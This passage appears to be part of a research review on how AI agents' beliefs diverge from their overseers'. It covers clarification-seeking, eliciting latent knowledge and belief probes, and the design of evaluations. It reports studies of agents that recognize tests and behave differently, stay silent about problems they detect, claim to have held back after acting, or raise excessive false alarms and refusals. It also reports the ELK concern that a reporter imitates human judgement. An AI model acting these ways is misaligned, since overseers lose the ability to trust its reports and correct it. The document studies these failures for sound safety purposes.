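Another approach is to have a separate agent look for missing information. The agent writing the code has to keep making progress, so it may be less likely to look for reasons to stop. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this division of work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of vague bug reports. The system resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions about simple tasks and more about complicated ones.

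*CONTRA* (2026), however, reports that both direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. Its own method first collects a wide range of possible questions, then removes those that the instructions already answer or that don't concern the task. With a limit of five questions, this gave the best $F_1$ scores for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Starting with a wide search makes sense because the filter can't add questions that the search missed.

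*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) uses a single agent and prompts it to estimate separately how confident it is in its next action and how uncertain it is about the request. The paper found that this improved clarification on several benchmarks. The distinction is useful because an agent can know exactly how to delete a database and still be unsure which one the overseer means. Neither a detector nor a second estimate helps when the available evidence looks complete but is wrong, like the shop's old settings file.

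### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

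This reward is generous toward questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total. If $p$ is the chance that a question will find a new gap, asking pays off on average when

$$0.55p>0.1(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{0.1}{0.65}\approx 15\%.$$

The model can therefore gain from asking even if five out of six questions are useless. Developers could increase the penalty to make an agent interrupt less.

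Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Training on either kind of task also improved the model's questions about the other kind, though by less than training directly on that kind did. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, and not just which database terms tend to need a definition.

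The transfer suggests that the model had not memorized facts about one type of work. But both types of task came from the same benchmark, with three to five gaps per task and the same simulated human. A model could therefore improve on both by learning to expect about four gaps and ask narrow questions. Testing it on tasks with no missing information as well would show whether it had learned when not to ask.

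*CLEAT* (2026) reports such a test for a different training method. Its agent asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Some of the other methods compared asked about as often but were much worse at judging when a question was necessary.

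## When the overseer lacks the agent's concepts

An overseer can compare world models with an agent only by asking questions that both understand. The shop's overseer and agent can settle which server is live because both know what "live" means. They can also clear up a word with two meanings, like "Torch", by spelling the meanings out. But an agent may rely on a concept that the overseer doesn't have. Suppose the shop's agent has learned from years of server logs that a pattern across thousands of measurements tends to come before data loss. No engineer has noticed the pattern, so the overseer can't ask about it.

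The overseer can still ask clear questions about the consequences, such as whether the shop will lose any orders. But it is hard to make sure the answer reflects what the agent predicts, rather than just what the overseer would find convincing.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and whose machinery an AI system operates. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

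Replacing the diamond with a convincing fake would also produce footage that people like. The predictor probably has to represent the swap internally to predict that footage. This knowledge is "latent" because the footage doesn't reveal it.

The developers could add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

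Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ the footage and $a$ the actions. The direct translator's answer is then $T(z)$ and the human simulator's is $H(v,a)$. People judge every training case correctly, so in all of them

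$$T(z)=H(v,a)=\text{the correct answer}.$$

Training that only checks answers can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Once the system finds a swap that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

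### Letting a person try to fool the others

One remedy is to find training cases in which the two reporters disagree. A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool others who watch the footage. The operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly even when an observer would get it wrong. For example, if people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator might exploit one while the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give the wrong answer and be penalized in training.

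Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the direct translator on every case the operator could invent. But it still uses human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relies on a physical effect in transistors that nobody understands. The operator lacks that concept too, and so can't supply a training case for the attack.

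Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing complicated reporters, since translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating how a person reasons. This could fail if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for example, a rule for recognizing a person in the room could be longer than a description of human reasoning. They reject a method as soon as they can describe a possible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

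Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer $y$ honest if it is the most probable value of the quantity $Y$ according to the agent's own model $\mathcal{M}^A$, given what the agent observes, $o$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \geq\ \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid o)\quad\text{for every other value }\hat{y}.$$

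Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If training does not favor any one of the agents that perform perfectly, it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would give, including the mistaken ones. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs perfectly will give the evaluator's answers.

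The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is, and real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The problem can therefore arise even when no concept is missing, so asking a question in ordinary words isn't enough to make the answer trustworthy.

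### Goals stated in outdated terms

An agent can also develop new concepts after someone has given it a goal defined in terms of its old ones. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell from the definition whether it has reached the goal.

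de Blanc's proposal is to translate each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one. If $U$ is the old measure of how good a state is and $\phi$ is the translation, the agent uses $U\circ\phi$, which means that it translates a state and then applies the old measure. A program searches for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

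In a small test, an agent whose goal was to stand at the right end of a corridor believed that the corridor had four positions, then discovered that it had five. The program matched the old ends with the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The right end kept its full value, and no other position received any.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new second position full value and the middle position about half. Whether half is right depends on why someone wanted the agent there, so the agent would need to ask. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models.

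Instructions can become outdated in this way without any change in physics. Suppose the online shop has a rule against deleting backup files, and then moves to a storage service that saves data in small pieces, each shared by many backups. No single file is a backup any more, so an agent could delete one piece and make a week of backups unusable without breaking the rule as written.

### Translating into the overseer's terms

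Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that the agent should explain its decisions in the user's vocabulary, whatever concepts it uses internally. In their method, the user supplies a list of terms with examples of when each applies. For each term, the software trains a classifier to decide whether the term is true of a given internal state of the agent. The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the agent uses the terms to explain why the alternative is worse.

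In one test, which used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the user asks why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The software looks for a condition that is missing at that point but present in every sampled situation where walking left works. "No skull on the left" fits, so the software gives that as the explanation.

If the user had supplied only "on a ladder" and "holding the key", the software would find situations where walking left works without either of them. It would eliminate both terms and report that the vocabulary is insufficient. This gives the overseer a useful warning of a gap in the shared terms, even if neither party suspected one, but it doesn't identify the missing concept. The software could also miss the gap if a term happened to be true in all the sampled situations. In one test, it gave the correct explanation a probability of only about 51%, because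 the condition was so common that finding it in the samples was weak evidence.

In a user study based on a puzzle game, 23 people who received these explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for 25 people who saw only a highlighted part of the screen. The missing condition was that the player had to turn on a switch, which is easy to put into words, so the study doesn't test concepts for which people have no word.

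### Teaching people the agent's concepts

People can also learn some of a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could still be predicted from its internal activity. But the overlap may be less complete in the parts of a model that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another strong chess model and identified human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that drive its better play.

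In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish its preferred continuation from worse ones. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the patterns passed both filters. This isn't an estimate of how much people could learn, because some of the rejected patterns were familiar or applied only to a single position.

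Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule that out, but the study didn't have one.

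The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions, which suggests that people can sometimes understand a concept they have no word for. But even after the lessons, they missed more than half of the puzzles. They were also some of the best players in the world, in a game where a stronger program can supply the right answer. An overseer deciding whether to approve a deletion has neither advantage.

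### Reading beliefs from internal activity

If an agent's answers can't be trusted, its internal activity might provide evidence of what it believes. Researchers often look for this evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from this activity. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a very small language model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, and so was right half the time. A probe of the same model was right 89.8% of the time. The model's activity therefore contained information that its answers didn't reveal.

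*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information predicts what an agent does. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The table shows how accurately probes identified the situation before the model began its written reasoning and after it finished.

| What the probe identified | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
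|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Its position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The prompt tells the model whether it has the key and shows the whole grid, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The probes also became less accurate just before the action, when an overseer would most want to use them. But the model's choices matched its apparent beliefs better after reasoning than before.

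The model didn't always act sensibly on a correct belief. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Editing the model's internal activity to favor an action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that recommended a different action changed its choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it already preferred another one. Neither a probe nor the agent's answers can therefore replace checking the command itself.

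Probes for what a model believes about its user are harder to verify. Earlier probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 94% to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a simple program that used only the wording of the conversations did about as well, scoring 92% to 98%. The model may still have beliefs about its user, but these probes can't establish that it does. A probe for whether the shop's agent thinks its overseer knows about the backups would need to be tested on conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer.

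All these probes look for something that a researcher has already named, so they can't discover a concept that people lack. Newer tools produce open-ended descriptions instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer any question in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. But like the reporter in the diamond example, such a tool could learn to give plausible answers instead of translating that activity.

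*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that avoids training on human answers. One language model turns a piece of internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. The method trains the two models together, so the text has to preserve useful information. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the texts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview sometimes believed they were being tested without saying so.

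A good reconstruction doesn't prove the text is true, since the two models could come to use words in ways a reader would misunderstand. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, says the texts can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. It also reports that editing the texts changed the model's output in some examples, so they can capture something that affects behavior. At present, such a text is a good reason to investigate an agent's assumption but a poor basis for approving an irreversible action.

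### Are the dangerous divergences the ones without words?

Ordinary words can probably describe most divergences in everyday work. Explaining Grigorev's state file or the access token at PocketOS takes no new concepts. Language models also learn from human writing, so they have words for most of what people care about. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI system would replace the human picture of the physical world with a completely different one. They worry more about messy internal calculations that don't correspond neatly to any human concept. They are unsure whether matching the AI's concepts to human ones accounts for 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge.

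Accident records are weak evidence that an agent's world model rarely differs from its overseer's in ways the overseer has no concepts for, because people can describe only the causes they have understood. Such differences may become more common as people give agents tasks that they can't do themselves. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could cost much more to train than one that only predicts its shape. Developers would then be tempted to use the predictions without the explanations.

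An overseer doesn't always need the agent's concepts to prevent harm. "The orders are gone" and "the diamond is gone" describe bad outcomes in plain words, even if the reasons are beyond human understanding. The missing concept matters much less if the overseer can check the outcome before it becomes irreversible, using a measurement that the agent's plan can't affect. For a deletion, a trial run can provide that check. Preventing harm is harder when the damage would appear only months later and the agent's own prediction is the only warning available. Asking the agent in ordinary words gives little protection then, because a reassuring answer could come from an accurate prediction or from a good imitation of what the overseer would believe.

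## What an evaluation would have to show

A benchmark score measures how often an agent raised the problems in one set of tasks. An overseer deciding whether to trust an agent with a live database needs evidence that, across the tasks the agent will be given, it raises the divergences that matter before acting on them. The score supports this broader claim only if several further assumptions hold, and any of them can fail even when the score is high.

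### From a score to a claim about reliability

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that many safety tests lack construct validity because evaluators describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. To predict an agent's behavior from the answers, an evaluator has to assume that the model will act as its answers describe once software connects it to real tools, and that its behavior in a few situations carries over to others.

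A test that lets an agent delete a database in an isolated copy of the system avoids much of this problem, because it records actions instead of answers. The tested agent must still have the same model, harness, instructions and tools as the one in use, since a change of harness alone can change how often an agent asks. The argument from score to reliability then depends on five premises:

1. The score reflects the agent's ability to recognize divergences, and not luck or general caution.
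2. The test had enough independent trials to rule out an unacceptable rate of misses.
3. The planted divergences resemble the ones that occur in real use.
4. The simulated overseer behaves like a real one.
5. The agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work.

### Tasks in matched pairs

An agent that questions every instruction will raise every divergence, so a test also needs tasks where nothing is wrong. The best way to provide them is to write two versions of each task that differ in one fact. In the online shop, both versions would tell the agent to clear the old test database and include a settings file that lists server A as the test server. The file is correct in one version, but in the other someone has since swapped the servers, and server A is taking customer orders. The agent should clear the database if the file is correct and raise the problem if it isn't.

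Because the instruction is identical in both versions, the agent can't infer the answer from its wording. Evaluators can test the other kinds of divergence the same way. They can test for divergence over reference by changing how many databases fit the phrase, over effects by changing whether the service's documentation says that backups survive a deletion, and over goals by changing whether the team's calendar shows a trial that needs the empty tables. The agent must be able to find this evidence, or it can't tell the versions apart without asking.

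Two more versions would make the test harder to pass by habit. In one, the agent's file is correct and the overseer wrongly believes that server A holds the test copy. If the agent only asks which server to use, the overseer will give the wrong answer, so the agent has to point out the recent orders. In the other, the overseer thinks the database has 40 tables when it has 43. This difference doesn't matter, so the agent should carry on without mentioning it.

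Existing tests meet some of these requirements.

| Test | Matched version with nothing wrong? | Kinds of divergence it comes closest to | Are some found only midway? | Can the user be wrong? | Does the user answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Yes, but it doesn't score needless questions there | Reference, goal | Yes | In the request, but not in an answer | Yes |
| AgentAbstain | Yes | Current state, reference, goal | Yes, in 97 of 263 pairs | In the request | No |
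| LHAW | The complete original task | Reference, goal | Not by design | No | Yes |
| AM-Bench | The complete original task | Goal | Not by design | No | No |
| Reservation and folder tasks | Yes | Current state, reference | Yes, in search results | In the request | Only in the retail version |

None of these tests includes an overseer who gives a false answer to a question, and none treats false beliefs about the effects of actions as a separate category. The cases of the lost backups and the mistaken server would therefore be hard to test with any of them. Most of the tests also start the agent with missing information that it could notice, but it is more dangerous for the agent to start with a false belief and see nothing missing.

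An evaluation should report results separately for each kind of divergence, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested on AgentAbstain averaged 67% on pairs where the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% on pairs where two sources of evidence conflicted. Conflicting evidence is the closest of their eight categories to the problem with the servers. Whether the agent could see the problem at the start or only midway made no significant difference to the scores.

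Researchers disagree about which kinds of underspecified request are hardest to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is usually easier to notice than missing information, because the competing readings are present in the request, while missing information leaves no trace. But LHAW's results suggest that a vague reference can be harder to notice than a deleted one. The difficulty of each kind may depend on the task, which is another reason to report results for each kind separately.

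### Four results to report together

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same combined score on AgentAbstain, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and held back correctly in 65.4% of those where it shouldn't. For Opus, the rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. The combined score doesn't help an overseer choose between them, though one worried about deletions would probably prefer Opus and one with thousands of routine tasks might prefer Gemini.

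An evaluation should report four results together: wrong irreversible actions, divergences raised before the agent acts, false alarms, and completed tasks. Any one of these is easy to improve by making another worse. For example, an agent that does nothing makes no wrong deletions but completes no tasks. Never asking the overseer anything prevents false alarms, but real divergences then go unraised too.

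AgentAbstain shows the difference between avoiding a wrong action and raising a divergence. When agents should have held back, they did so and said so in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. They went ahead without objecting in 19.7%, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have held back. An evaluator who checked only for wrong actions would count the 17.8% as successes.

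Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as "in time". *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts an agent's response to missing information into five types: it asks and waits, asks while proceeding, proceeds and flags its assumptions, proceeds without flagging them, or omits part of the work. Before an irreversible action, only asking and waiting protects the overseer. If the action is easy to undo, asking while proceeding or flagging an assumption can be enough.

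Even task completion can be hard to measure automatically. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer in tau-bench, a customer-service test, and then judge the result. Of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from known errors in the benchmark, but it is common enough that people should check a sample of the automatic scores.

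### Why most alarms can be false

Paired tests contain a divergence half the time, but real work probably contains far fewer. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks contain a divergence that matters. The agent raises 90% of these, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other tasks. In 1,000 tasks, this gives:

| | Agent raises an alarm | Agent doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 18 | 2 | 20 |
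| No divergence | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.10}=\frac{18}{116}\approx 16\%.$$

The same agent would have a precision of 90% in a test made up of matched pairs, where there is one ordinary task for every task with a divergence instead of 49. Precision on a benchmark therefore predicts precision in real work only if both have the same share of divergences. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on that share, so evaluators should report both so that overseers can calculate the precision for their own tasks.

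For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. Current agents may be well above that. Opus 4.7 failed to act in 23.5% of the AgentAbstain tasks where it should have acted. If all of those failures were unnecessary refusals, only about 6% of its refusals would be justified when 2% of tasks contain a problem. The true share is probably higher, because some of the failures were likely ordinary mistakes. An evaluation would need to count those separately.

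A high share of false alarms may be acceptable if each alarm takes seconds to answer and missing a real one would destroy a company's data. But when five out of six alarms are false, the overseer is likely to start approving actions out of habit, and 90% recall then protects them less than it seems to.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials, each with a divergence, and misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still have a $0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$ chance of this perfect result. The trials therefore rule out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, after $n$ trials without a miss, the upper limit is

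$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the agent encounters 1,000 divergent tasks a day, a 1% miss rate means ten misses a day. To show that the detector misses no more than one a day, evaluators would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. To show that it misses no more than one a week, they would need about 21,000. A single miss in the original 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, or 16 misses a day. If 2% of tasks are divergent, the agent would be handling 50,000 tasks a day, and a 10% false-alarm rate would produce 4,900 false alarms a day.

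These calculations assume that each trial gives new information. But test items often share a template, a simulated service or an author, so an agent that passes one is likely to pass others like it. If a test repeats each template $m$ times and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 to 1, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

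With 30 templates, ten runs of each and $\rho=0.5$, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 55 independent trials. The upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 5%, or more than 50 misses a day.

Some of the best results so far come from the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which the three newest models never acted when a search showed that two records matched. Each model had 80 runs, five on each of 16 templates. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's failure rate would be 3.7%. But if a model always behaved the same way on a given template, the 80 runs would count as only 16 trials, and the limit would be 17%. The result is still impressive, but it can't establish a very low failure rate.

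Evaluators can get more information from a fixed budget by writing new kinds of tasks than by repeating old ones. They also have to redo at least some of the trials when the developer replaces the model, because the earlier ones tested a different agent. Running more trials doesn't help if the tasks are unlike the ones the agent will face.

### Planted and natural divergences

People who write test tasks can plant only divergences they have thought of, and they tend to choose ones with a clear answer. Elfeki and colleagues required every gap in HiL-Bench to have a single objective resolution, and human auditors reviewed each task five or six times. These measures make the scores more reliable, but the tasks may then leave out the confused or half-formed beliefs that real overseers hold.

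Some evidence suggests that planted gaps can look natural. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators assessed 50 real and 50 artificial gaps in descriptions of research ideas without knowing which were which. They judged 93% of the real gaps and 91% of the artificial ones to be plausible. But plausible gaps can still be much more common in the test than in real use, or much easier to notice.

An unrealistic mix of tasks can change scores a lot. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares artificial questions for a document-search system with questions from real users, who mostly wanted the same few pages. A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the artificial ones. A benchmark that spreads differences between the agent's and overseer's world models evenly over many topics could similarly give a misleading score to an agent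 whose overseers keep making the same few mistakes.

The best check is to collect divergences from real use. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a possible source. It contains coding sessions from 707 software projects, with labels for the moments when users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real sessions and finds that the overall rate of misalignment falls over time, but violations of the user's constraints make up a growing share of it. Evaluators would therefore need to refresh their sample regularly.

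Complaints reveal only the problems that somebody noticed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied problems that agents had admitted to, but it got around this limit by measuring how common false reports were in a separate sample, where it compared each report with the record of the work before it.

To find divergences, evaluators could sample irreversible actions at random, including ones nobody complained about. They would ask the overseers what they had believed about the task, then compare the answers with the session log and the state of the system. Overseers may misremember, so evaluators should interview them soon after the action and before they learn how it turned out. Evaluators could then turn each confirmed divergence into a test task by restoring the session to the moment before the agent acted.

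### Simulated overseers and real ones

Most tests use a language model to play the user, because thousands of conversations with people would cost too much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested the same agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might start by asking for help with a return.

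A user who supplies the missing facts before the agent has to notice they are missing makes a test of divergence too easy. The people in the study were also playing a role, so they may have known more about their assigned tasks than real customers know about their own.

Changing the simulated user can affect the results as much as a new version of the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated user's personality also affects results. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of coding tasks with a neutral simulated user and 22.7% with a demanding expert.

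Judging whether a simulated user is good enough is difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or forgetting the user's constraints. Of four existing sets of quality measures, three detected five or six of the faults each, and the other detected none. Some combined scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed those measures in response to these failures.

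A simulated overseer that approves everything is a particularly serious fault in this kind of test. If an agent says it is about to delete the database on server A, and the simulated overseer approves where a real one would object, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent explained the problem badly or the overseer ignored what it said.

A realistic simulated overseer would also be wrong sometimes. Suppose an agent raises 90% of divergences and then does whatever the overseer says. If 10% of the overseer's answers are wrong, the agent acts correctly in 81% of the divergent tasks. An agent that checks the answer against the system could do better, but both agents would get the same score in a test with a perfect overseer.

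Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. If the evaluation is meant to support a claim about oversight, those people should include overseers who would use the agent in practice, and they should work from their own beliefs instead of a script.

### Agents that recognize a test

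An agent may be more careful when it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The result shows that models can recognize tests when asked, but not that they think about whether they are being tested while they work.

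The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of them. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect varies in size and direction between models, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

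Searching an agent's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough to rule out that it recognizes one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated but didn't always express it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

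Matched pairs give some protection against an agent that recognizes a test, because it still has to find the recent orders on server A to know which version it has received. But the agent may look for them only because it suspects a test, and then the score would measure what it can do rather than what it usually does.

Evaluators can check for this in three ways. They can run the agent with the same software, files and messages that it has at work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that models judged audits built this way to be more realistic than ordinary automated audits in 62% to 82% of comparisons. They can also tell the agent that it is in a test and see whether it raises more divergences. A large increase would mean that the score depends on whether the agent believes it is being tested, but finding no increase is weaker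 evidence that it doesn't, since the agent may already have recognized the test. Finally, they can compare the test results with the random sample of irreversible actions from real use, which is the strongest check because those actions were never part of a test.

### Agents that know and say nothing

An agent can also detect a divergence and not mention it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,383 runs in which a user's stored preferences conflicted with the agent's instructions for a task. Agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. In the other 89%, they disclosed nothing.

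The agents' output format explains much of this silence. In 98.8% of the runs where agents settled the conflict by calling a tool, the agents output only the call, so they had no natural place to mention a problem. The models were also fairly old or small. Developers could require a short note with every irreversible command, and evaluators could then check whether agents use it to report conflicts.

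Evaluators also need to be careful about concluding that an agent knew about an ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that older models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, and most were 60% to 80% accurate. But they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their answers. Many of these models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will appear to recognize nearly every ambiguity, so evaluators also need to test its judgment on matched pairs of ambiguous and clear questions.

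In AgentAbstain, when the problem appeared only midway, agents had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the cases where they failed to hold back. But an agent can see evidence without understanding it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that read a proof with a faulty step, restated the step in its correct form, and then approved the proof. They seem to have described the argument they expected instead of the one in the file. An agent could likewise read a log showing new orders on server A and still believe that A was the test server.

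An evaluator can separate these cases by copying the session just before the irreversible action and asking the copy a neutral question, such as when server A last took an order. If the copy answers correctly without looking anything up, but the original deletes the database without comment, the agent had the fact available and didn't use it or didn't report it. The evaluator can then ask the copy which server is live, to test whether the agent understood what the fact meant. A correct answer is only suggestive, because the question itself may prompt the copy to make the connection.

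The distinction affects what developers should fix. An agent that never looked at the orders needs a better search or a rule requiring it to check them, while an agent that understood the problem and stayed silent needs different training or instructions. Such training can probably help, since Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported.
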